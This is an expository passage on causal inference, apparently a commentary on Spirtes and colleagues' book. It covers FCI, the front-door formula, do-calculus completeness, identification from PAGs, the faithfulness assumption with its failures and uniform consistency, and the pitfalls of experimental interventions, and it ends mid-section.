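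The algorithm is incomplete, meaning it may return "unknown" for an effect that is calculable in principle. Theorems 7.3 and 7.4 give only sufficient conditions, and the algorithm uses only conditional independencies. Spirtes and colleagues said they did not know how close their conditions came to extracting everything possible from the data.

### What to measure

The book compares several surveys that might be used to study smoking and cancer. It considers three possibilities: smoking causes cancer and the two have no common cause; a gene causes both and smoking does not cause cancer; or smoking causes cancer and the gene causes both. The table shows what can be learned with the algorithm in each case.

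| Measured besides smoking and cancer | What is true | Can we tell whether smoking causes cancer? | Can we predict the effect of a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any of the three | No | No |
| Income | Gene only | Yes, it does not | Yes, no change |
| Income | Smoking only, or both | No | No |
| Income, parents' smoking | Smoking only | Yes | Yes |
| Income, parents' smoking | Both | No | No |
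| Income, parents' smoking, tar deposits | Both | No | No |
| Income, parents' smoking, tar deposits, cilia damage | Both | Yes | No |
| Income, parents' smoking, genotype | Both | Yes | Yes |

If the gene accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer, income alone is enough to show that smoking does not cause it. Income is then associated with smoking but not with cancer, and under faithfulness that could not happen if smoking caused cancer.

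If smoking causes cancer, showing this from the survey requires data on two separate influences on smoking. Income and parents' smoking both have edges into smoking, which makes smoking a collider between them. Neither is related to cancer given smoking, so the edge between smoking and cancer must point to cancer. Both influences may share hidden causes with smoking.

The case is harder when smoking causes cancer and a hidden gene causes both, because no set of measured variables then makes income and cancer independent. If we don't condition on smoking, they are dependent because income affects cancer through smoking. If we do condition on it, we open the path income → smoking ← gene → cancer. FCI therefore keeps an edge between income and cancer, and we can no longer use income to direct the edge between smoking and cancer.

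Tar deposits lie between smoking and cancer in this example. Measuring them shows that smoking causes tar, but not that tar causes cancer. Measuring cilia damage, another cause of tar, shows that tar does cause cancer, because cilia damage is independent of cancer given tar and smoking. If tar did not cause cancer, cilia damage and cancer would be dependent when tar is held fixed. The investigator then knows that smoking causes cancer through tar, but not how much of the correlation between smoking and cancer is due to the gene. Someone who already knew that income could be connected with cancer only through an effect of smoking could have concluded that smoking causes cancer even without measuring tar.

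Predicting the size of the effect this way requires a survey that includes every common cause of smoking and cancer, which Spirtes and colleagues concede may be difficult. Unlike ordinary adjustment, the method does not require the investigator to assume that the list of common causes is complete, because the independence of income and cancer provides a test. But the test can be weak. Suppose that in a linear model a one-unit rise in income changes smoking by 0.1, and that a hidden cause biases the estimated effect of smoking on cancer by 0.2. A regression of cancer on smoking and income would give income a coefficient of only 0.02 in magnitude. A survey could easily be too small to detect that coefficient and still produce a seriously wrong forecast.

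### When the graph is known but a cause is hidden

Measuring tar deposits is enough to predict the size of the effect, even if the gene is unmeasured, when the investigator already knows the causal graph. The following invented survey illustrates this.

| | Share of population | Have tar deposits | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 50% | 80% | 28.2% | 18.2% |
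| Non-smokers | 50% | 10% | 13.8% | 3.8% |

The cancer rate is 26.2% among smokers, 4.8% among non-smokers and 15.5% overall. Suppose we know that smoking affects cancer only through tar, and that a hidden gene affects smoking and cancer but not tar. We can then predict the effect of a smoking ban in two stages.

Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so under a ban 10% of people would have tar deposits, the same share as among non-smokers today. The gene confounds tar and cancer because it makes people smoke and smoking produces tar, but holding smoking fixed blocks that path. The back-door formula gives a cancer rate of 0.5 × 28.2% + 0.5 × 13.8% = 21% if everyone had tar, and 0.5 × 18.2% + 0.5 × 3.8% = 11% if nobody did. The rate under a ban is therefore 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 11% = 12%.

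In the surveyed population, half the people carry the gene, including 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Among people with tar, 30% of carriers and 12% of non-carriers develop cancer. Among people without tar, the rates are 20% and 2%. Someone who knew these figures would also predict a cancer rate of 12%, but the calculation above did not use them.

Pearl's front-door formula states this calculation in general. For a cause X, an intermediate variable M and an outcome Y,

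P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(m | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)]

The front-door criterion has three conditions: every causal path from X to Y must pass through M, no back-door path from X to M may be open, and X must block every back-door path from M to Y. The data must also contain every combination of X and M that the formula uses.

The front-door formula follows from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that mix interventions with observations. The investigator uses the rules to seek an equivalent expression that has no do-operator and can therefore be estimated from observational data. Each rule applies when X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph with certain arrows removed.

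- To drop an observation, P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), delete the arrows into X.
- To replace an intervention with an observation, P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), delete the arrows into X and those out of Z.
- To drop an intervention, P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), delete the arrows into X and those into any member of Z that is not then a cause of anything in W.

The second and third rules extend the book's invariance conditions to cases where another intervention is already in force. Zhang notes that the first rule follows from the other two.

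According to Tian (2012), in *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects*, which first appeared in 2004, the main difficulty with using the rules is that they do not indicate which one to apply next. Tian and Pearl had developed a systematic procedure that groups two measured variables together if a chain of hidden common causes links them. It then tries to calculate the factor for each group it needs. This approach gives a simple test for an intervention on a single variable. The effect on all the other variables is predictable exactly when no chain of hidden common causes links the manipulated variable to one of its own direct effects. In the tar example, the gene links smoking to cancer, but the only direct effect of smoking is tar, so smoking passes the test.

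In 2004 Tian did not know whether an effect might still be predictable when the procedure failed. Two teams answered this question in 2006. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) describe a complete algorithm called ID in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, a paper from the same year as the original proof. The algorithm either returns a formula for the effect or finds a structure called a hedge, which proves that no formula exists. They also showed that the do-calculus is complete, meaning that if an effect is predictable from the graph and the observed distribution, some sequence of the three rules will produce the formula. Huang and Valtorta (2012) reached the same result independently in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*.

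The simplest hedge consists of an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines X, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In one model, Y is 1 if X doesn't match the coin, and 0 otherwise. In another, Y is always 0. Without intervention, X always matches the coin, so both models produce the same data, with Y always 0. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y becomes 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second. An investigator with only observational data, however much, cannot know which result to expect.

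Tian found cases where an intervention's effect on the outcome within a subgroup can be predicted even though its joint effect on the outcome and subgroup membership cannot. The effect within the subgroup is a ratio, and in these cases an unknown factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Shpitser and Pearl gave a complete algorithm for effects within subgroups too. A doctor who chooses a second treatment after seeing the results of the first needs to predict effects of this kind.

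All these results take the graph as given, and in the tar example the prediction depends heavily on it. If there were no gene, and smoking caused cancer directly as well as through tar, the same survey table could result, but a ban would reduce the cancer rate to 4.8%, the present rate among non-smokers, rather than to 12%. In the table, each pair of smoking, tar and cancer is dependent whether or not we condition on the third variable, so FCI could not decide between the two explanations.

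Measuring income and cilia damage as well would establish that tar causes cancer, but FCI still could not rule out an additional direct effect of smoking. Other information in the data might. Suppose that income influences smoking and has no other connection with cancer. If smoking acts only through tar, then at any given level of tar the quantity

sum over s of P(cancer | income, s, tar) × P(s | income)

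must be the same for people of every income. With a direct effect of smoking and a hidden gene, it would generally vary. This is a constraint on the distribution, but not an independence among the measured variables, so FCI does not test for it.

Verma and Pearl had already found a constraint of this sort when the book appeared. Spirtes and colleagues said they could not promise a complete prediction procedure because nobody understood all the constraints that hidden variables impose. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models*, Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2012) describe many of these constraints as independencies that appear only after one divides the distribution by a conditional probability. If the division corresponds to an intervention, the constraint is called a dormant independence.

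### Complete methods for learned graphs

An investigator who has only a PAG cannot apply the ID algorithm to every graph it represents, because those graphs may contain any number of hidden variables. Even with double-headed arrows representing hidden causes, the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of measured variables. Later researchers therefore looked for rules that apply to the PAG itself.

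Zhang adapted the do-calculus to PAGs. Two variables joined by an arrow in a PAG may also have a hidden common cause, and Zhang called an arrow visible if the data rule this out. In the simplest case, an arrow from A to B is visible if some third variable has an edge into A and no edge to B. The arrow from smoking to cancer in the genotype example is visible because income has an edge into smoking and no edge to cancer. Zhang's rules then give P(cancer | do(smoking), genotype) = P(cancer | smoking, genotype) and P(genotype | do(smoking)) = P(genotype). Together these reproduce the book's formula. The rules do not allow the same step for an intervention on genotype, because a hidden variable might affect both genotype and cancer.

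Zhang also replaced Theorems 7.3 and 7.4 with conditions that are both sufficient and necessary. If the conditions fail, the causal structure of at least one graph compatible with the PAG does not guarantee invariance. In one example with four variables, X, Y, Z and W, every pair has an edge except X and W, which are independent given Y and Z. Every mark in the PAG is a circle. The book's theorems fail to establish that P(W | Y, Z) is invariant when someone manipulates X, because X – Y – Z – W qualifies under them as a path that might connect X to W. The path does not connect them in any graph compatible with the PAG, and Zhang's conditions show that the probability is invariant.

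Zhang's version of the calculus was incomplete, and the right sequence of rules was hard to find. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, gave a systematic procedure for predicting the effects of interventions on any set of variables from a PAG. It could predict every effect that covariate adjustment could, and some others, but it missed some predictable effects. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019), in a sequel with the same main title, gave a procedure that finds all of them. They call an effect identifiable from a PAG if it is identifiable in every causal graph the PAG represents, with the same formula in each.

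Their algorithm follows Tian and Pearl's strategy of splitting the calculation into groups of variables. A PAG does not show exactly which variables share hidden causes, so the algorithm groups variables that might share one in some compatible graph. It also groups variables joined by an edge with circles at both ends, because the PAG contains too little causal information to separate them. Any formula the algorithm finds is correct for every compatible graph, and if it finds none, then provably no such formula exists. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) extended the result to effects within subgroups and proved that a revised calculus for PAGs is complete.

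These results confirm the book's answer of "unknown" when the survey includes tar and cilia damage but not the gene. The PAG now has an arrow from smoking to cancer, since smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer, but the arrow is not visible. One of the compatible graphs contains both a direct effect of smoking on cancer and a hidden gene. In that graph no formula gives the effect of smoking on cancer, so no method that relies on the PAG alone can predict it. An investigator who could rule out the direct effect, from knowledge of biology or from the income constraint, could still use the front-door formula.

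In 2015, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Jarvisalo expressed the candidate graphs as a logical formula and used a solver to apply the do-calculus across all of them without listing each one. This approach makes it easier to add background knowledge, because the formula can include it, along with experimental results, even if no standard diagram could represent the remaining graphs.

The work from Zhang to Jaber and colleagues allowed hidden common causes but assumed that selection into the study did not distort the data. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, removed that assumption. Their algorithm is again complete, and it also works with PAGs that certain procedures learn from a mix of observational data, experiments and background knowledge. It predicts the effect of the intervention under the same selection. For the study that recruited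 only people with at least one of two diseases, this would be the effect among people with at least one of those diseases, which may differ from the effect in the general population.

All these methods need a PAG of the whole system, which can take a long time to learn when there are many variables. LV-IDA, Malinsky and Spirtes's (2017) extension of IDA to allow hidden common causes, has the same drawback. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation*, avoid learning the whole PAG when the question concerns one treatment and one outcome, such as smoking during pregnancy and the baby's birth weight. They prove that if any set of measured variables is suitable for adjustment, the treatment's Markov blanket contains one. The search can therefore be limited to the blanket, which is the smallest set of variables that makes the treatment independent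 of all the rest.

One of their rules generalises the income test. In the book's example, it requires a variable, such as income, that is related to cancer given genotype but unrelated to it given genotype and smoking. If there is one, and smoking could not have affected genotype, then adjusting for genotype gives the effect of smoking. Another rule applies when the gene accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. If income is related to smoking but not to cancer, smoking has no effect on cancer. If no rule applies, the method returns the effect as undetermined.

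Liu and colleagues compare their method with three earlier local ones. Two of these, CEELS and LSAS, assume that neither the treatment nor the outcome affects any other measured variable. They could therefore go wrong in a study of smoking that measured tar deposits, which smoking causes. The third, LDP, does not need this assumption, but it sometimes fails to find a suitable adjustment set when one exists. Liu and colleagues' method needs neither this assumption nor causal sufficiency, and it finds an adjustment set whenever the data determine one. This guarantee covers only effects that adjustment can recover, and Jaber and colleagues point out that many identifiable effects have no adjustment set.

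## The faithfulness assumption

Several earlier predictions treated a lack of correlation as evidence of no effect. For instance, in the survey where a gene accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer, FCI rules out an effect of smoking on cancer because income is correlated with smoking but not with cancer. The Markov condition alone does not justify this inference. It implies that certain variables are independent, but never that any two are dependent, so a graph with an edge between every pair of variables is compatible with any data. The faithfulness assumption rules out that graph whenever the data contain an independence.

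Spirtes and colleagues also state a weaker condition, minimality, which holds when removing any arrow from the true graph would violate the Markov condition. Zhang and Spirtes point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008) that minimality helps little unless the investigator already knows the causal order, because for every ordering of the variables some graph satisfies both conditions.

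Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, describe what faithfulness adds when two variables may have a hidden common cause. Without it, the effect of one variable on the other could have any size, whatever the data look like. Faithfulness implies that the effect is zero if the variables are independent, but still leaves its size open if they are correlated. The assumption also excludes most of the 18,300 different sets of conditional independencies that four variables can have, because graphs without cycles can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

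### When two influences cancel

Suppose that each unit of T raises X by 0.6 and Z by 0.5, that each unit of X lowers Z by 0.3, and that all three variables have variance 1. The correlation between X and Z is then

−0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0

Someone who measures only X and Z finds them independent and, assuming faithfulness, predicts that manipulating X will not change Z. But the manipulation removes T's influence on X and leaves the direct effect of X on Z, so raising X by one unit lowers the average of Z by 0.3.

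Measuring T as well makes the prediction worse. X and Z are independent but become dependent given T, as they would if T were a collider, so the PC algorithm returns X → T ← Z. Raising X actually lowers Z and leaves T unchanged, but according to this graph, raising X by one unit raises T by 0.6 and leaves Z unchanged. The wrong graph entails exactly the independencies in the population, so a method that relies on independencies could not detect the mistake even with a larger sample.

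Much larger effects can disappear in the same way. In an example from Robins and colleagues, smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, while a hidden variable raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8. Smoking and disease are then uncorrelated.

A famous table that the statistician E. H. Simpson invented in 1951 has this structure too. It shows how many of 52 patients survived.

| | Untreated | Treated |
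|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Women | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Everyone | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Treatment is associated with better survival in both sexes, but women survive less often and are more likely to be treated, so the association disappears when the figures for both sexes are combined. Spirtes and colleagues point out that in the only graph faithful to this table, treatment and survival both cause the patient's sex. They would naturally reject that graph in favour of the unfaithful one. Background knowledge can prevent an error in such cases, as it would in the first example if the investigator knew that T came before X and Z.

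### The measure-zero argument

The main defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. In the first example, X and Z are uncorrelated only if the effect of X on Z is exactly −0.3. If the three coefficients are a (T on X), c (T on Z) and b (X on Z), each combination of their values is a point in three-dimensional space. The combinations that cancel satisfy b = −ac and form a surface. A surface has no volume, so a point chosen at random from the space has probability zero of landing on it.

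Theorem 3.2 of *Causation, Prediction, and Search* extends this argument to every linear model without cycles. It concerns partial correlations, which measure the association between two variables when others are held fixed. A partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is zero only if the coefficients and variances satisfy some polynomial equation. The solutions of each equation have no volume, and a model with finitely many variables has finitely many of these equations, so any probability distribution over the coefficients and variances that gives probability zero to sets without volume also gives probability zero to unfaithful models. Spirtes and colleagues expected the same result for discrete variables but did not attempt a proof, which Meek published in 1995.

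Pearl defends the assumption by arguing that faithful independencies are stable. If X and Z are independent because nothing connects them, they stay independent when the strengths of other effects change slightly, but independence that results from effects cancelling out disappears. Others appeal to simplicity, since a faithful graph always has fewer free parameters than an unfaithful one that fits equally well. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians assume something similar whenever they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero.

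The measure-zero argument assumes that nothing tunes the coefficients to each other. A smooth probability distribution over them expresses that assumption but gives no evidence for it.

### Thermostats, dog bites and deterministic relations

Critics of faithfulness, including Cartwright, object that some systems, both natural and engineered, are structured so that influences cancel. In a house with a thermostat at a constant setting, whether the furnace is on at noon affects the temperature a few minutes later but not that evening, because the thermostat compensates in the meantime. The Markov condition does not entail that the evening temperature is independent of the furnace's state at noon, but this independence is no coincidence, because the thermostat is designed to produce it.

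The same problem may arise in economic policy. Suppose a central bank changes interest rates just enough to offset each shock to inflation, and sometimes also changes them for unrelated reasons. Shocks and inflation will be independent, but dependent given the interest rate. The PC algorithm would return shock → interest rate ← inflation, which implies that changing interest rates has no effect on inflation. A government that relied on this prediction might abandon the policy that was keeping inflation stable.

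Faithfulness can also fail without two paths cancelling. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a story by the philosopher Michael McDermott in which a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and whether he presses the button at all affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. This independence arises because the middle variable records both whether he presses the button and which hand he uses, so an argument about improbable coefficients does not apply.

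Deterministic relations can also violate faithfulness. Suppose a switch determines whether a heater has power, and power usually, but not always, warms the room. If we hold the switch fixed, the power doesn't vary, so it is independent of the temperature. The switch and the temperature are also independent given the power. The PC algorithm would therefore delete both edges to temperature and predict that cutting the power has no effect on the temperature. Data sets often contain deterministic relations, for example when one column is calculated from another. Spirtes and colleagues built on work by Dan Geiger to extend d-separation so that it finds the extra independencies, but they did not offer a search algorithm for these cases.

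### Violations that the data can reveal

One cannot directly check whether a distribution is faithful to the true graph without knowing that graph, but one can check whether it is faithful to some acyclic graph. Zhang and Spirtes call a violation of faithfulness detectable if the distribution is not faithful to any acyclic graph, and undetectable if it is faithful to a wrong one.

The dog-bite and thermostat cases are both detectable. In the dog-bite case, bite and explosion are independent whether or not the terrorist's choice of hand is held fixed. If the choice were a collider, holding it fixed would make them dependent; if it were not, they would be dependent unless it was held fixed. Neither possibility fits. Another detectable case has two fair coins and a bell that rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they do not. The bell is independent of each coin separately but depends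 on the two together.

Zhang and Spirtes split the part of faithfulness that the PC algorithm needs into two conditions. *Adjacency-faithfulness* requires that two variables with an edge between them be dependent given any set of other variables. *Orientation-faithfulness* applies to two variables that share a neighbour but have no edge between them. If the neighbour is a collider, the two variables must be dependent given any set that contains it. Otherwise, they must be dependent given any set that does not contain it. If the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold, every violation of orientation-faithfulness is detectable.

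This result led to a modified algorithm, Conservative PC. Suppose that birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, and that the two effects cancel exactly, so pills and thrombosis are independent. PC deletes the edge between them. Because it did not have to hold pregnancy fixed to do so, it treats pregnancy as a collider, which wrongly implies that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Conservative PC also tests other sets of variables, and pills and thrombosis are still independent when the chemical and pregnancy are both held fixed. Since one set that makes them independent contains pregnancy and another does not, Conservative PC marks the direction as ambiguous.

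Undetectable violations are more limited than the general objections suggest. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov and minimality conditions, they can occur only if the true graph contains a triangle (three variables with an edge between each pair) and influences within it cancel. T, X and Z form a triangle, as do the shock, the interest rate and inflation. Violations without this kind of cancellation can be detected from the independencies, so the measure-zero argument addresses the right cases. But Zhang and Spirtes concede that macroeconomic control, which Hoover had discussed, is an exception to the claim that exact cancellation is improbable.

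Measuring an intermediate variable can make an otherwise undetectable violation of faithfulness detectable. Suppose T affects Z only through M and through X, and the investigator measures M. The true graph no longer contains a triangle. X and Z are still uncorrelated, so PC deletes their edge and leaves the chain X – T – M – Z. That chain entails that T and Z are independent given M, but in the data they remain dependent unless X is also held fixed. From this contradiction alone, the investigator can tell that something is wrong but not which edge is missing.

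### When influences almost cancel

Now suppose that X lowers Z by 0.25 instead of 0.3. The correlation between X and Z is −0.25 + 0.30 = 0.05, so faithfulness holds. But a standard test on 400 cases, with a 5% false-positive rate, detects this correlation only about 17% of the time. In the other 83% of samples, someone who accepts the test result predicts no effect.

The table shows how often the test detects the correlation. With 4,200 cases, it does so 90% of the time, but if the effect is −0.295, even this sample is far too small.

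| Effect of X on Z | Correlation | 400 cases | 4,200 cases | 420,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.05 | 17% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| −0.295 | 0.005 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| −0.2995 | 0.0005 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Every row approaches 100% as the sample grows. But at any sample size, an effect close enough to −0.3 keeps the figure near 5%, the false-alarm rate. So the investigator cannot know how large a sample to collect without already knowing roughly how large the effect is.

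Statisticians describe this difference with two kinds of consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution that the assumptions allow, its probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the worst of those error probabilities approaches zero. Writing n for the sample size and P for the true distribution,

- pointwise: for every P, the limit of P(error with n cases) is 0;
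- uniform: the limit of [the largest P(error with n cases) over all P] is 0.

Under the uniform definition, wrongly reporting no effect counts as an error only if the true effect is at least some chosen size, however small, because no test could distinguish zero from every tiny effect. Answering "no conclusion" is not an error, but a method that always gave that answer would not qualify as consistent. Only uniform consistency lets an investigator choose a sample size in advance that keeps the risk of error below, say, 5% whatever the truth is.

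### No sample size is always large enough

*Causation, Prediction, and Search* seemed to contradict a common view among statisticians that consistently estimating an effect from observational data requires measuring every common cause and knowing the order of events. Robins and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the book, found that its methods are pointwise but not uniformly consistent.

| What the investigator knows | Assumptions | Pointwise consistent test? | Uniformly consistent test? |
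|---|---|---|---|
| The order of events; all common causes measured | Markov | Yes | Yes |
| The order of two events; a common cause may be hidden | Markov | No | No |
| The same | Markov and faithfulness | Yes, of whether the effect is zero | No |
| The order of three events; common causes may be hidden | Markov and faithfulness | Yes | No |
| No common cause is hidden; the order of four variables is unknown | Markov and faithfulness | Yes | No |

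These results also assume that the data define every conditional probability in the model. In the first four rows, the variables take finitely many values.

The fourth row covers the kind of reasoning that used income to show that smoking causes cancer. Even if smoking is harmless, a hidden common cause combined with influences that nearly cancel can produce almost the same data.

The last row shows that the problem can also arise without hidden variables. That row applies to the lung survey, where inferring the arrow from lung damage to coughing depends on evidence that lung damage is a collider between smoking and asbestos. If smoking and asbestos each affect the lungs only slightly, that evidence is weak, and the data may look almost the same as data from a graph in which coughing causes lung damage.

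The proofs all use the same idea. For any sample size, one can construct two distributions that are faithful to their graphs but so similar that the sample will rarely distinguish them. The two distributions nevertheless imply substantially different effects, so a method that usually gives the right answer for one will usually give the wrong answer for the other, unless it declines to answer. This argument applies however the method works, whether it uses independence tests, Bayesian methods or scores for whole graphs.

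For linear Gaussian models, Robins and colleagues prove that measuring more variables cannot make a uniformly consistent test possible if the causal order is unknown and any number of common causes may be hidden. They also show that when common causes may be hidden, no valid confidence interval for the effect is guaranteed to exclude false values as the sample grows.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that errors are common. In a Bayesian analysis with a fixed, smooth prior over the parameters, the near-cancellations that can cause errors occupy a shrinking part of the parameter space as the sample grows, and their probability approaches zero. In the two-variable example, an investigator who starts with a reasonable belief that there may be no hidden common cause can therefore become confident that there is no effect. An investigator who considers the absence of a hidden common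 cause extremely improbable relative to the sample size will remain undecided.

Conventional adjustment for measured common causes also has this problem if those causes are continuous or have very many possible values. No uniformly consistent test then exists without further assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities vary with them. A randomised experiment avoids the problem because randomisation makes the effect equal to an observable difference between groups, and uniformly consistent tests exist for such differences. Robins and colleagues describe the practical consequences for observational studies as controversial. They mention sensitivity analysis as one option, in which the investigator calculates how much the conclusion would change with different amounts of hidden confounding.

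### Strong faithfulness and its cost

The most direct repair is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012, first published in 2003), Zhang and Spirtes define λ-strong faithfulness for Gaussian variables. It holds when every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is greater than some fixed number λ in absolute value. Under this assumption, standard algorithms are uniformly consistent without modification, even if common causes may be hidden.

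Besides excluding near-cancellations, the assumption requires every direct effect to be either absent or reasonably strong. If λ is 0.1 in the example with T, X and Z, the effect of X on Z cannot lie between −0.4 and −0.2. A nonzero effect also cannot be smaller than about 0.1 in either direction, because X and Z would then be almost independent given T.

Some graphs cannot meet a high threshold. If three independent causes influence one variable, their squared correlations with it cannot add up to more than 1, so they cannot all have a correlation above about 0.58. The highest λ that every graph can satisfy depends on the number of variables.

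In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) describe Kalisch and Bühlmann's 2007 proof that PC is uniformly consistent for linear Gaussian models with sparse graphs, even if the number of variables grows as any fixed power of the sample size n. The number of neighbours per variable must grow more slowly than n. The smallest nonzero partial correlation may shrink as n grows, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√n even if the number of neighbours stays fixed.

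An analysis by Uhler and colleagues in 2013 indicated that strong faithfulness will probably fail unless its threshold, λ, is very small, especially with many variables. A surface of exact cancellations has no volume, but the band of near-cancellations around it does, and a graph can have a great many such surfaces. Ten variables have 11,520 different correlations and partial correlations, and twenty have about 50 million. Strong faithfulness fails if even one that the graph does not force to be zero is smaller in absolute value than λ. The measure-zero argument therefore offers little reassurance about a search with a limited sample. For any smooth prior, some λ is small enough to make violations improbable, but detecting correlations that small may require an enormous sample.

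### Declining to answer

An algorithm can instead assume less and leave more questions open, as Conservative PC does for the directions of arrows. Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z, with coefficients of 0.2 and all variances equal to 1. With 400 cases, a test will detect the correlation between X and Y about 98% of the time, and likewise for Y and Z. But the correlation between X and Z is only 0.04, and the test will miss it about 87% of the time. When it does, PC treats Y as a collider and gets the arrow between Y and Z backwards. Conservative PC also tests whether X and Z are independent given Y. It usually finds that they are and marks the direction as ambiguous.

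If the edges are correct, Conservative PC can direct an arrow wrongly only if some test reports a dependence that does not exist. Standard tests control the probability of that error, so given correct edges, the inference of directions is uniformly consistent under the Markov condition alone. In Joseph Ramsey's simulations, which Zhang and Spirtes report, Conservative PC was significantly more accurate than PC on moderate samples and almost as fast, even when faithfulness held. The directions it leaves ambiguous can allow several patterns, a situation that *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) addresses.

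Wrongly deleted edges are harder to deal with. Zhang and Spirtes had proposed in 2003 that every partial correlation between two variables should be at least k times the strength of the direct effect between them, for some positive k. On this assumption, a small correlation means a small effect, but weak effects are allowed. The k-triangle-faithfulness assumption of Spirtes and Zhang applies a similar requirement only to triangles:

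|partial correlation of X and Z| ≥ k × |direct effect between X and Z|

The requirement applies to every conditioning set that leaves open the path through the triangle's third variable. If that variable is a non-collider on the path, these are the sets that exclude it. If it is a collider, they are the sets that include it.

In the main example, T is a common cause of X and Z, so the plain correlation between X and Z has to meet the requirement. If k is 0.1, the effect of X on Z cannot lie between about −0.33 and −0.27, but it can be as close to zero as we like. An effect of −0.25 is allowed because it produces a correlation of 0.05, above the required 0.025. The investigator can now calculate a sample size, because any effect of 0.25 or more in magnitude must produce a correlation of at least 0.025. A single test needs about 16,800 cases to detect a correlation of that size 90% of the time.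 With 400 cases, the effect of −0.25 would still usually go undetected.

Spirtes and Zhang's procedure estimates direct effects as follows:

1. Search for edges and directions, marking a direction as ambiguous when the tests do not agree on it.
2. Resolve the ambiguities in every consistent way, and test whether each resulting pattern satisfies the Markov condition.
3. If any pattern fails, return "unknown" for every pair of variables.
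4. If they all pass, estimate the effect as zero where there is no edge. For each variable whose edges all have directions, estimate the effects of its parents by regression. Return "unknown" for the remaining edges.

They prove that the procedure is uniformly consistent, meaning that the worst-case probability of any returned estimate being wrong by more than a chosen amount approaches zero as the sample grows. The procedure may still miss an edge. But if the missing edge had a strong effect, step 2 would very likely detect a violation of the Markov condition in a large enough sample. Any edge still missing after this check is probably weak, so an estimate of zero is close to the truth.

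The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the number of variables stays fixed as the sample grows, and that no variable is almost completely determined by the others. The procedure is slower than PC, and its tests are less powerful because they have to hold more variables fixed at once. With ten ambiguous triples of variables, step 2 may have to check up to 1,024 patterns. Spirtes and Zhang did not know how well the procedure would perform on realistic sample sizes, or whether k-triangle-faithfulness was substantially more likely to hold than the strong version.

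Wang and Spirtes (2021) extended the method beyond linear Gaussian models in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects*. They measure the strength of an arrow from X to Y by the largest change in the distribution of Y between two values of X, with Y's other parents held fixed. The variables can be discrete, or continuous with probabilities that change smoothly, but no conditional probability may be too close to zero. Every common cause must also be measured. This version returns "can't tell" when the data do not determine an effect.

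## Interventions that do not do what the graph assumes

An investigator can have the right graph and plenty of data and still make a wrong prediction, because the policy affects the system in a way she did not expect. The arrows from the policy variable into the system are hard to check in advance because nobody in the survey lives under the policy, so the data cannot show which variables it will change. Spirtes and colleagues treat such unexpected effects as a common cause of failed forecasts, and much of experimental design is meant to prevent them.

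### Changing more than the intended variable

Suppose researchers test a painkiller by giving it to half the patients, and all the patients know which half they are in. Being in the treated group then changes both whether a patient takes the drug and how much relief she expects. If the drug does nothing, but 60% of patients who expect relief report it, compared with 40% of the rest, the trial will show a benefit of 20 percentage points. If everyone gets a pill and nobody knows which pills are inert, both groups have the same expectations, and the apparent benefit disappears.

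Spirtes and colleagues explain blinding as a way to ensure that the experimenter directly manipulates the treatment and nothing else that matters. They explain concerns about "chronic wounding" in animal drug trials similarly, since the wounds might affect the outcome whatever the drug does.

The policy determines which trial gives the better forecast. Doctors usually tell patients what they are prescribing, so the unblinded trial correctly predicts what prescribing the pill will do. The blinded trial correctly predicts that a cheaper inert pill would work just as well, as long as patients believed in it.

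Randomisation alone doesn't solve the problem. In an example from the book, an experimenter makes one randomly chosen group smoke 20 cigarettes a day and forbids the other group to smoke. The example assumes that tobacco smoke is harmless but that a chemical in some of the cigarette papers causes lung cancer. The smokers get more cancer, and the experimenter blames the smoke. Random assignment rules out earlier differences between the groups as an explanation, but the assignment is itself a common cause of inhaling smoke and being exposed to the chemical.

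Ronald Fisher suggested that randomisation guarantees a valid test if the treatments come last among the events that might affect the outcome. The book points out that this does not help an experimenter who has no reason to suspect that the cigarette paper causes cancer. Her trial would still correctly predict the effect of banning those cigarettes, because a ban removes the paper along with the tobacco. But she would expect no benefit from changing the paper, even though that would prevent all the extra cancers.

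### Reversible mechanisms and new connections

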